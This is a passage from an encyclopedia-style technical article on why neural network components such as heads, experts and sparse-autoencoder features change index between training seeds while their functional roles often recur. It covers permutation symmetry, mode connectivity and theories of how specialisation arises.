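# Stability of learned functional specialisation across random seeds: why component indices permute while roles recur

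## Seeds, component indices and functional roles

In machine learning, the stability of learned specialisation across random seeds is the degree to which the parts of a neural network develop the same roles in each training run from a new random start. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Usually nobody assigns roles to its parts in advance. Training adjusts the weights until the output is good enough, and in the process different parts come to handle different kinds of input.

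Researchers who study the inside of a trained network often identify its components by index, such as head 3 of layer 5 or expert 12. If they retrain the network from a different random seed, the same index will usually refer to a component with a different role, though another component may well fill the original role. Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, observed this in a network with only five such components, where much the same division of roles recurred across five training runs while the indices changed. How widely this holds affects how much researchers can learn about other networks by studying one.

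### Runs and what the seed fixes

A run is one complete training of a network from one seed, the number from which a formula generates the run's random choices. Reusing a seed repeats those choices. The network begins with random weights because parts that started out identical would receive identical adjustments and never differ. The training program then takes the data in small batches, measures the error on each batch and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds share their architecture, data and settings, and differ only in the random choices.

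The seed controls different things in different studies. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained the Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds per size and the same code, data and settings. The seeds changed the starting weights and the composition of the batches. Because the program shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, the sequences themselves differed slightly between runs, as well as their order. Anthony's seeds changed both the starting weights and which four fifths of the reasoning problems the network learned from, so a difference between two of those runs could come from either source.

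Networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds tend to score similarly, but this does not show that they are the same internally. In the Pythia runs, accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, yet agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Five kinds of component

A component is a part of a network that a researcher can single out, and its index is the number that identifies it in the code. Five kinds of component matter here.

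A hidden unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number. Its index is its position in the layer's list of units. In the image network InceptionV1, unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Zoom In*).

Attention heads are components of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens available to it and combines information from those tokens according to the weights. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. Each layer has several heads, so a head's index gives its layer and its position within that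 layer.

An expert is one of several parallel sub-networks in a layer, and a small learned part called the router sends each token to only a few of them. In an illustration from *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), the token "We" goes to experts 1 and 3 and the token "love" to experts 2 and 4. These numbers are the experts' indices, which correspond to positions in the router's list of scores.

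A gated state resembles an expert, except that every state runs on every input and a learned gate sets the proportions of the mixture. Anthony's network has five gated states, numbered 1 to 5, each a list of four numbers.

The last kind, the sparse-autoencoder feature, does not belong to the network itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, meaning the numbers that one of its layers produces. Units such as 4e:55, with several unrelated triggers, are hard to interpret, and the hope is that an SAE will separate the triggers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

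$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $z$ is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and $\hat{h}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $h$. Training minimises $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha L_{reg}(z)$. The second term is optional and controls how sparse $z$ is; some versions instead keep only the few largest coefficients. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space. A feature is one of these directions together with its coefficient, and its index is the column number. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues use 16,384 features for one layer of the language model GPT-2.

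### What counts as a role

A component's role is what it does, described without its index. The role includes which inputs engage the component, what it then contributes to the rest of the network, and what goes wrong without it. Researchers establish the last part by ablation, which means removing one component from a trained network and, without further training, measuring what changes. They can remove a component by setting its output to zero or by replacing that output with the value it takes on an altered input. Anthony dropped one gated state at a time and rescaled the remaining gate weights.

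Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats shared function as the minimal standard for calling components of two models the same, wherever they sit in the models. Trott's own experiment looked for "1-back" heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token, but it recorded only where heads attended, which Trott notes is necessary but not sufficient for establishing their function. According to Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, even two SAE features that point in nearly the same direction can respond to different parts of an image, so removing one may change the network's output differently from removing the other.

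Specialisation means that components of the same kind have taken on different roles. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026), for example, most experts mainly handled one or two classes of image after training, while one or two experts handled many classes.

Expert roles are less clear-cut in large language models. For each expert in two such models, *RouterInterp* (2026) took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would select it and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would yield one group, but the average was 10.8 in one model and 11.3 in the other, only slightly fewer than random assignment would give. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) likewise found that specialisation patterns in pretrained models are hard for humans to interpret. A role may therefore be a long list of conditions with no convenient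 name, and the strength of a claim that it recurred depends on how many of those conditions were compared.

The same role can appear at different indices in different training runs. Suppose someone trains a small language model with a single layer of four heads from seed 1 (run A), and again from seed 2 (run B).

| What engages the head | What it contributes | What fails without it | Run A | Run B |
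|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | The identity of the token before | Common word pairs | Head 1 | Head 3 |
| Text inside brackets | Which type of bracket is open | Closing the bracket correctly | Head 2 | Head 1 |
| The end of a sentence's subject | Whether the subject is singular or plural | Verb endings | Head 3 | Head 4 |
| Nothing in particular | Almost nothing | Nothing measurable | Head 4 | Head 2 |

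Both runs contain the same four roles, but each role has a different head index in each run. A researcher who ablated head 1 in each run and averaged the results would find a moderate loss on word pairs and a moderate loss on brackets, a pattern that matches no head in either network. An occasional match between indices would not mean much, because randomly assigning four roles to four heads keeps one role at the same index on average. Of the 24 possible assignments, 9 keep none.

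A third run might have two heads that share the work on brackets and none that tracks the subject. Renumbering its heads could not make it match the other runs, because its set of roles would be different.

### Three things that papers call a seed

In a paper, "seed" can refer to the seed used for training the model, for training a tool that researchers apply to the model, or for sampling data for an analysis. Confusing these seeds leads to wrong conclusions about what is stable.

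Only a new model-training seed produces a new network. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) varied this seed, training 50 copies of each of their smaller language models from scratch and five copies of each 12-layer version.

Most SAE studies vary the seed used to train the SAE, not the language model's seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the SAE's starting weights. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% of features had a close counterpart under another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. The two figures come from different models, SAE sizes and matching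 criteria, so they are hard to compare. Both describe differences between SAEs; Llama itself, including any roles its components had, stayed the same throughout. The SAE seed can control more than starting weights. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), it also selects the data samples.

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) is a good illustration of the role of the random seed used in an analysis. It covers ESM-3 and ESM-C, two protein models that learn to fill in missing amino acids in sequences. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations, and the models can use one copy to fill a gap in the other. The researchers looked for the circuit for this task, a minimal set of connected components that accounts for most of the performance. They estimated how much the model's confidence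 in the correct amino acid depended on each component by comparing the intact sequence with a version in which they had altered the second copy. Then they added components to the circuit, starting with the most important, until it preserved 85% of the model's performance on their measure with everything outside it ablated.

They ran the whole procedure once for each of five seeds. Each run used a fresh sample of 1,000 sequences, half for finding the circuit and half for testing it. In ESM-3, for repeats with mutations, 180 attention heads appeared in at least one of the five circuits, and 149 of those appeared in four or more. Neurons were much less consistent, with 3,394 of 9,461 appearing in four or more. In ESM-C, about the same proportion of heads met that threshold, but fewer than one in five neurons did.

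Pomerants and colleagues report "high cross-seed stability" for heads, but they measured it across different samples of proteins in one trained ESM-3, not across five separately trained copies. The experiment gives good evidence that the same heads matter whichever proteins are sampled, but no evidence about whether a retrained ESM-3 would have such heads at all. The researchers could tally heads by index because an index always refers to the same head in a fixed model. The same tally would be meaningless across retrained models, where an index need not refer to the same head.

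Stability under one kind of seed does not imply stability under another. A role could persist through every change of sample but disappear on retraining, or it could recur in every retrained model while an unreliable tool identified a different set of features each time. In the neuron counts, changing only the choice of sequences, with the model held fixed, changed most of the list. Anyone comparing neurons between retrained models has to allow for that much noise before attributing differences to the training seed.

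### Two claims about retrained networks

One claim about retraining a network is that component indices carry no meaning from run to run. In the essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads" in the smallest Pythia model, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. Trott argues that there is basically no reason to expect the heads at those indices to do the same work after retraining. This is because the network has a permutation symmetry, which means that renumbering interchangeable components, along with their weights, leaves its function unchanged.

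The argument applies only to a head's position within its layer. Layers run in a fixed order, each working on the output of earlier ones, so a layer number can be meaningful, but how meaningful has to be measured. Trott found that across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, 1-back heads formed at nearly the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their layer was less predictable. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

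No symmetry guarantees the other claim, that roles recur, so it has to be tested empirically. It is known as the universality hypothesis. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the third of three "speculative claims" about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." As evidence, they reported that units detecting curves, and units detecting a boundary between fine and coarse texture, appeared in image networks of several designs, including networks they had trained from scratch. They called this evidence anecdotal and noted that it could mislead, because a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would fire on many of the same pictures without being the same feature.

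The universality hypothesis is much broader than the claim about seeds because it also covers different architectures and tasks. Retraining the same recipe with a new seed is its easiest test. A role that doesn't recur even then is unlikely to be universal, but recurrence isn't enough to establish universality, since the role may be specific to that recipe. Olah and colleagues described how the answer would affect research. If the strongest form of universality held, researchers could catalogue visual features in a kind of periodic table and use it on every new model. If universality were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing.

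Six years later Bali and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet systematically quantified how similar the learned components of different models are. Meanwhile, much of the debate has moved to whole representations. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024 holds that networks trained on different data and objectives converge on a shared statistical model of reality. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that this hypothesis and its rivals conflict because their proponents use measures of different strength. Those measures compare how two networks arrange the same inputs, for instance which inputs lie close together. Agreement on them does not settle whether components recur, because rotating all of a network's activation vectors together preserves every distance between inputs but mixes the individual units beyond recognition.

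## Why a component's index means nothing across runs

Permutation symmetry, which Robert Hecht-Nielsen described in 1990, is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units. The network computes

$$y = W_2\,f(W_1x+b).$$

Here $x$ is the input and $f$ is the nonlinear function, applied to each unit separately. For unit $i$, row $i$ of $W_1$ holds the incoming weights, entry $i$ of $b$ is the bias (a constant added to the weighted sum of inputs), and column $i$ of $W_2$ holds the outgoing weights.

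A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list by $P$ reorders it, and multiplying by the transpose $P^\top$ restores the original order, so $P^\top P$ changes nothing. Since $f$ does the same thing to every unit, the reordering can come before or after it. Hence

$$W_2\,f(W_1x+b) = W_2P^\top P\,f(W_1x+b) = (W_2P^\top)\,f(PW_1x+Pb).$$

The right-hand side is a network with weights $PW_1$, $Pb$ and $W_2P^\top$. It contains the same units in a different order and gives the same output for every input.

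For example, let $f(u)=\max(0,u)$ and

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

On the input (5, 1), unit 1 outputs 5 − 1 = 4 and unit 2 outputs 1 + 1 = 2, so $y$ = 2·4 + 3·2 = 14. Swapping the units gives

$$W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad b'=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2'=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

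Unit 1 now outputs 2, unit 2 outputs 4, and $y$ = 3·2 + 2·4 = 14 again. The outgoing weights have to move with the units, because with the old $W_2$, $y$ would be 16.

A layer of $n$ different units can be ordered in $n!$ ways, and the counts for successive layers multiply. For a network with three hidden layers of 512 units each, *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives roughly $10^{3500}$ equivalent settings of the weights.

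### Heads, experts and features

An attention layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so their order does not affect the result. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. If all four move together to a new index, the layer computes the same function.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, outside some special cases, two attention layers that compute the same function have the same number of heads and differ only in the order of the heads and in changes inside a head that cancel out. For example, multiplying the query matrix by an invertible matrix and the key matrix by a matching inverse leaves the head's attention unchanged. Many current models encode word order by rotating queries and keys (rotary encoding), which rules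 out most of these internal changes but still allows the heads to be in any order.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that two heads that attend identically can each supply a fraction of what a single head would supply. This special case matters for counting roles because the same role then occupies two indices, with no effect on the output.

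An expert can change its index without affecting the model's output if its row of router weights moves with it. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) uses this symmetry to align independently trained models. Gated states, including Anthony's five, can also move if their gate weights move with them. A sparse autoencoder has the form of the one-hidden-layer network above, so a feature keeps its function if its encoder row, bias and decoder column move together. The same is true of versions that keep only the largest coefficients.

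### Why every index is equally likely

The symmetry shows that the renumbered networks are equally good, but not that training reaches them equally often. Training might, for all the algebra above implies, always put the same role on unit 1. Ruling that out takes three premises:

1. The starting weights of the components are independent draws from the same distribution.
2. Renumbering the components leaves the loss (the error that training reduces) unchanged on every batch.
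3. The training rule treats components alike, so that renumbering the weights before an update has the same effect as renumbering them afterwards.

Write $\theta$ for all the weights and $\pi\theta$ for the same weights after renumbering. Because the components' starting weights are independent and identically distributed, a run is as likely to start from $\pi\theta_0$ as from $\theta_0$. Because $L(\pi\theta)=L(\theta)$, the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each weight, moves with the weights: $\nabla L(\pi\theta)=\pi\nabla L(\theta)$. A step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ from the renumbered weights therefore gives

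$$\pi\theta-\eta\nabla L(\pi\theta)=\pi\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)\big),$$

which is the ordinary step, renumbered. Repeating this for every batch shows that if a run from $\theta_0$ ends at $\theta_T$, a run from $\pi\theta_0$ on the same batches ends at $\pi\theta_T$.

Adam, the usual training rule for transformers, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g$ and one of $g^2$. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, it computes

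$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\quad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\quad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}.$$

Adam uses the same constants for every weight and starts both averages at zero. Renumbering the weights therefore renumbers $g$, $m$ and $v$ in the same way, so Adam satisfies the third premise too.

All $n!$ renumberings of the final network are therefore equally probable. A given component has a given index in $(n-1)!$ of them, so the probability that it has that index is $(n-1)!/n! = 1/n$. In a layer of eight heads, a role that one head performs in every run will be at index 3 in one run out of eight on average.

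The premises hold closely in ordinary training. Standard recipes draw all the weights in a layer from one distribution and set the biases to the same value. Dropout switches off random units during training, each with the same probability. Computer arithmetic is a small exception. Rounding depends on the order of addition, so a renumbered run would drift slightly from the original, but rounding has no obvious tendency to favour a particular index. Repeating the same seed does restore the same indices. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, reran one of their seeds in full and reproduced its training measurements to the precision they report.

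There is also direct evidence that the starting weights help determine which unit gets which role. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) takes pairs of trained networks, finds the renumbering of units that best aligns them, applies it to their untrained starting weights, and averages those weights. The resulting network performs significantly above chance although neither set of starting weights has been trained, so part of the correspondence between units exists before training.

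Statisticians call this problem label switching. A mixture model describes data as coming from several groups, each with its own mean, and the fit is equally good whichever group has the label 1. Suppose the data form two equally large groups around 0 and 10. If the prior assumptions treat the labels alike, averaging over all the plausible fits gives an estimated mean of 5 for both "group 1" and "group 2", although neither group in the data has a mean near 5. Statisticians usually avoid this by requiring the means to be in increasing order or by relabelling the fits before averaging them.

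Researchers who average weights over seeds also need to match the hidden units first. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on successive periods of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, with ten seeds per period, to see how the weights changed over time. Guan had to renumber the hidden units of the ten networks into a common order before comparing or averaging any weights.

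### Where an index does carry meaning

Runs that continue from a shared checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) are an exception because they do not draw new starting weights. Head 3 of layer 5 starts as the same head in all of them, and its role stays at that index unless further training moves it. This is one reason averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually works, while merging independently trained models remains difficult, as Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) note in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*. Comparing components by index is reasonable for such runs, though the match still needs checking.

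Other designs have a loss that depends on the numbering. A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations from a small initial group of features, then from progressively larger ones, so broad features tend to get low indices. Features within the same group remain interchangeable. Topographic networks place units on a grid and penalise neighbours that respond differently. Reflecting the whole grid leaves the loss unchanged, so a role can move between runs, but its neighbours should move with it. Group normalisation rescales activations in blocks of consecutive units, so membership of the same block can be meaningful even though each unit's index is still arbitrary.

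A layer's number can carry meaning, but a role can still change layers between networks that behave identically. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small networks, each with two hidden layers of two units, to decide whether a point lies in the upper left quarter of a square. One network applies its vertical test in the first layer and its horizontal test in the second, and the other does the reverse. Both compute the same function on the square, yet none of the four renumberings of the hidden units makes the networks match, or even allows their weights to be mixed without loss of performance.

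Finally, the wiring may treat components differently. Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, studied a small transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states, $z_L$ and $z_H$. The same weights $f$ perform both updates, and only one of them receives the encoded puzzle $\tilde x$:

$$z_L\leftarrow f(z_L+z_H+\tilde x),\qquad z_H\leftarrow f(z_H+z_L).$$

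To see what the states contained, the researchers passed each through the layer that normally produces the final answer. $z_H$ always gave a completely filled grid, sometimes with wrong digits. $z_L$ left some cells blank, and which cells were blank changed from one update to the next. Each state kept the same role in all five seeds on both tasks. If the two labels had been interchangeable, five runs would all have agreed about one time in 16, and ten runs across the two tasks about one time in 512.

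When Shen and colleagues also gave the puzzle to the $z_H$ update, the two formulas became identical, and the division between the roles nearly disappeared. Sudoku accuracy fell from about 59% to about 51% across the variants they tried. On mazes the average difference was smaller, and only one of 12 comparisons was statistically significant. Starting the sequence with a different learned marker for each kind of update also separated the roles' updates, and raised Sudoku accuracy from 52% to 58% even when both updates received the puzzle.

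The two states were never fully interchangeable, because the network's answer always comes from $z_H$, and $z_L$ updates twice as often. Those differences were not enough to produce the visible division, but they may determine which state gets which role. The state that produces the complete grids both lacks the puzzle input and supplies the answer, so either property could explain its role. Decoding the states of the reversed variant, where only the $z_H$ update receives the puzzle, would separate the two explanations.

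The states also interacted differently across runs, even though their labels were fixed. When the researchers froze $z_L$ on Sudoku, $z_H$ revised its grid much more in one of three seeds and less in the other two.

### How much of the difference between runs is renumbering

If two runs differed only in the order of their units, renumbering the units in one run would make the weights identical. More realistically, renumbering might bring the weights close enough to average. Averaging without renumbering can fail badly, even for two networks that compute the same function. In the two-unit example, both networks output 18 on the input (1, 5). Averaging their weights produces two identical units that ignore the second input, and the output drops to 5.

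Researchers measure this damage with the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between two sets of weights:

$$B=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\big[L(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B)-\lambda L(\theta_A)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_B)\big].$$

When the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that nearly all solutions that ordinary training finds are connected in this way after suitable renumbering. The formal version, which *REPAIR* (2022) restates, applies only to networks with enough units per layer.

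Ainsworth and colleagues provided the best-known early support for the conjecture. They used algorithms that search for the renumbering to remove the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits, and between very wide versions of ResNet, a standard image network, trained on small photographs. A barrier remained between ResNets of normal width. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, renumbering reduced the barrier by 67%. Their two-layer counterexample shows that the conjecture depends on which solutions training favours, but it does not refute the conjecture, because they wrote its weights by hand. A failed search does not refute it either, because there are too many renumberings to check.

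The results for very wide networks are weaker evidence of matching units than they seemed, because a low loss barrier can occur with no correspondence between individual units. Ito and colleagues averaged independently trained networks without renumbering their units. For a ResNet 32 times the usual width, accuracy fell by about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points with renumbering, and shuffling the units at random did little harm. The loss barrier also nearly vanished once they rescaled the averaged network's confidence. In such wide networks, the two computations can run almost independently inside the average, which then behaves like a vote between the two originals. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies merging on the same principle.

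Transformers have a further symmetry that renumbering does not cover. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, which holds a vector of numbers for each token. If the model uses a normalisation called RMSNorm, rotating these vectors, and rotating all the weights that read from or write to the stream to match, leaves the output unchanged. Models with the older LayerNorm can be rewritten to use RMSNorm. Theus and colleagues measured how much this symmetry matters in small six-layer transformers for images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and text.

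| Loss barrier after | Images, 10 classes | Images, 100 classes | Text (small GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Renumbering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Renumbering and rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Renumbering removed most of the barrier, and rotation removed most or all of the rest. When the researchers tuned the alignment to lower the loss, the order of heads and feed-forward units hardly changed; the improvement came from adjusting the rotation. But a rotation of 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable numbers, so it is a much more flexible correction than a renumbering.

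The equal-probability argument only partly extends to rotations. Gradient descent treats all directions alike, and so do starting weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Adam rescales each coordinate's update using that coordinate's past gradients, so it can make some directions of the residual stream special, but those directions are still equally likely to get any index.

Linear connectivity is harder to find at larger scale. Tran and colleagues found it reliably when they reinitialised and retrained only the first attention layer and froze everything else. When they reinitialised the whole model, they found it only on small datasets. They did not find it on ImageNet or three large text collections, even after extensive searches over head orders and seeds. Their method may have missed a suitable alignment, since nobody has a complete description of the symmetries across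 the layers of a deep model.

Even where pairs of networks align, a common numbering for all runs may not exist. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), earlier evidence supports only a separate renumbering for each pair. A numbering that aligns runs A and B might have to change before either matches run C.

Renumbering components and rotating activations does not remove every difference between networks, even very simple ones. Truong and Phan trained five networks on handwritten digits with a procedure that pushes them all towards the same simple geometry. For each ordered pair, they rotated the first network's final activations to fit the second's, attached the first network's classification layer to the second network's activations, and recorded the average scores for each digit. From these scores they correctly identified which network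 had supplied the classification layer in all 20 pairs, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1 in 120. The rotations left a reconstruction error of about 13%, so a more flexible alignment might remove some of the remaining differences.

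## Why roles recur, and when they do not

Renumbering explains why a role changes index between runs. The usual argument for why the role recurs makes four claims: the task has parts that benefit from different treatment, the architecture allows components to differ, training enlarges the small random differences between components until each has its own role, and the resulting division of labour depends more on the task than on the random start. If all four are true, every seed should produce roughly the same set of roles. If only the last is false, every run will still specialise, but the roles will differ between runs.

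### Tasks with parts and components free to differ

Theorists can build a task whose parts they know exactly. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, used inputs that fall into $C$ clusters. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers scattered around the centre of its cluster $c$, and the network has to predict

$$y = f_c(w_c\cdot x) + s_c\,g(w_g\cdot x) + \text{noise}, \qquad \sum_c s_c = 0.$$

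Each cluster $c$ has its own function $f_c$ and direction $w_c$. All the clusters share $g$ and $w_g$, but the factors $s_c$ sum to zero, so the shared term raises the output in some clusters and lowers it in others. These effects cancel for a plain network, which treats all the data together. Kawata and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of training on one such task, no neuron of a plain network ever aligns with $w_g$ beyond chance level. A mixture of experts can learn both terms, because the effects no longer cancel once the router separates the clusters.

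Specialisation can also arise without separate experts. In the same proof, the plain network's neurons still align with the clusters' own directions $w_c$ and miss only the shared direction. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) found strong specialisation in plain networks with one hidden layer and no router. Their data had 25 clusters, each with its own centre and predictive direction. They called a neuron specialised if its weights lay close to the plane containing one cluster's centre and direction (a cosine of at least 0.9). Between 16% and 78% of active neurons met this threshold, depending on the activation function, compared with essentially none when they randomised the weights' orientation. With ReLU, the function $\max(0,u)$, the share was 15.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points over three seeds.

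A more serious doubt is whether ordinary tasks have such parts. In both studies, the researchers built the clusters into the data. Text may not divide so neatly, since the inputs routed to a typical language-model expert fell into about eleven unrelated groups. Where the data have no clear divisions, there is no reason to expect two runs to divide them in the same way.

### How a small lead becomes a role

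At the start of training, the experts in Kawata and colleagues' model are nearly alike. Their neurons point in random directions, so a neuron's alignment $a$ with any particular $w_c$ is tiny, around $1/\sqrt d$, but it differs slightly from neuron to neuron. Early in training a favourable alignment grows roughly as

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,a^{k-1}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning rate and $k$ is the information exponent of $f_c$, the degree of the lowest term in its expansion in Hermite polynomials (a standard family for normally distributed inputs). When the exponent is high, a neuron gets almost no useful gradient until it points in roughly the right direction.

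In an example with $k=4$ and $d=10{,}000$, the best-aligned neuron of one expert starts with an alignment of 0.012 and that of another starts at 0.010. Solving the equation gives $1/a_0^2 - 1/a^2 = 2\eta t$, where $a_0$ is the starting alignment. The first neuron reaches 0.10 when $2\eta t$ is about 6,844. The second then has $1/a^2 = 10{,}000 - 6{,}844$, so its alignment is only about 0.018. The first neuron's alignment was 20% larger at the start and is now more than five times as large. With $k=2$, growth would be proportional to $a$ and the lead would stay at 20%, which is one reason the theorem requires $k>2$.

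The router then makes the difference permanent. Its gradient is larger for experts that have begun to learn a cluster's direction, so it learns to send that cluster to them and away from experts that have learned more about other clusters. From then on, each expert trains only on its own cluster. Kawata and colleagues reset the experts' weights at this point, so only the router preserves the division.

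Their theorem guarantees that the trained mixture predicts $y$, apart from the noise, to within any chosen average error, with probability at least 0.99 over the data and the starting weights. It assumes that:

- the clusters are equally common and their number stays fixed as $d$ grows;
- the directions $w_c$ and $w_g$ are nearly perpendicular to one another, and exactly perpendicular to the cluster centres;
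- all the $f_c$ and $g$ are polynomials with the same even information exponent above 2, and with lowest terms of equal size;
- the activation functions meet several technical conditions, one of which is that certain coefficients never change sign during training;
- there are at least of the order of $C\log C$ experts;
- training runs in stages: experts, router, experts again, then output weights.

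The theorem shows that specialisation can be guaranteed, but not for ordinary training, which updates the router and experts together. Its conditions may be stricter than necessary. In a simulation with two clusters and eight experts, Kawata and colleagues used functions with exponent 3, which the proof excludes, and the experts still divided the clusters.

The condition on the number of experts matters most for recurrence. Each expert specialises in the cluster it happens to align with best at the start, so the assignment is random. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove a precise version of this for the neurons of a plain network with very small initial weights. Early in training, each neuron turns towards a single cluster, determined only by the neuron's initial direction. The assignments are independent and all $K$ clusters are equally likely, so with $m$ neurons, the probability that every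 cluster gets at least one is at least $1-Ke^{-m/K}$.

If each neuron is equally likely to join any of 25 clusters, 196 neurons are enough to give a 99% probability that every cluster has at least one. With only 25 neurons, about 36% of the clusters would be empty on average, and the empty clusters would differ between runs. The full set of roles recurs in this model only because there are spare components. Which components fill a role, and how many share it, remain random.

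Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, tested whether unequal gradients produce unequal neurons. They trained networks to add two numbers modulo 31, where sums wrap round to 0 at 31. In the first hidden layer of 256 neurons, those with small gradients ended up with small outgoing weights, and about 84 were nearly unused. The effective number of neurons, $(\sum_j a_j)^2/\sum_j a_j^2$, where $a_j$ is now the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights, was about 154. When they rescaled every neuron's gradient to the same size without changing its direction, the effective number rose to 254.

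Training loss barely changed, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The inequality also developed during training, since the effective number was still close to 256 when the ordinary network first fitted its training data. This is good evidence that unequal gradients make the network rely on fewer neurons, but weaker evidence about roles, because the measure records how much a neuron contributes and not what it computes.

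### When the starting weights decide

In the models above, a random start nearly always leads to specialisation. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe networks where it may not. They call a network specialised when one neuron accounts for a feature of the data and the others stay inactive.

Their simplest network is linear, with two hidden neurons and one output. Neuron $i$ has incoming weights $w_i$ and an outgoing weight $h_i$, and it contributes $\omega_i = h_i\|w_i\|$ once its incoming weights have turned to the useful direction. Its weight imbalance is

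$$\lambda_i = h_i^2 - \|w_i\|^2.$$

Gradient descent with small steps changes $h_i^2$ and $\|w_i\|^2$ at the same rate, so $\lambda_i$ keeps its starting value throughout training. With inputs scaled to be uncorrelated and of equal variance, their equations imply

$$\tau\,\frac{d\omega_i}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda_i^2+4\omega_i^2}\;\,(s-\omega_1-\omega_2),$$

where $s$ is the total that the neurons have to learn and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The last factor is the remaining error, which the neurons share. A neuron with a large imbalance starts quickly even when its contribution is close to zero. If it removes the error before the other neuron gets going, the network specialises. If the two imbalances are similar, both neurons learn part of the answer.

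The equation also shows why a random lead is not always enough to give each neuron its own role. When both imbalances are zero (the case $k=2$ again), each contribution grows in proportion to its size, so the ratio between them never changes. Two neurons whose contributions start nearly equal therefore stay that way, and neither acquires a role of its own.

For nonlinear networks, Jarvis and colleagues used a "student" network with two hidden units, which learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" with one. They measured specialisation by entropy, for example that of the outgoing weights,

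$$H_h = -\sum_i |\tilde h_i|\log|\tilde h_i|,$$

where $\tilde h_i$ is weight $i$ divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Two equal weights give the maximum, 0.69, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.33. Low entropy after training means that one unit does most of the work. They also measured the entropy of the units' activity and of activity and weights combined.

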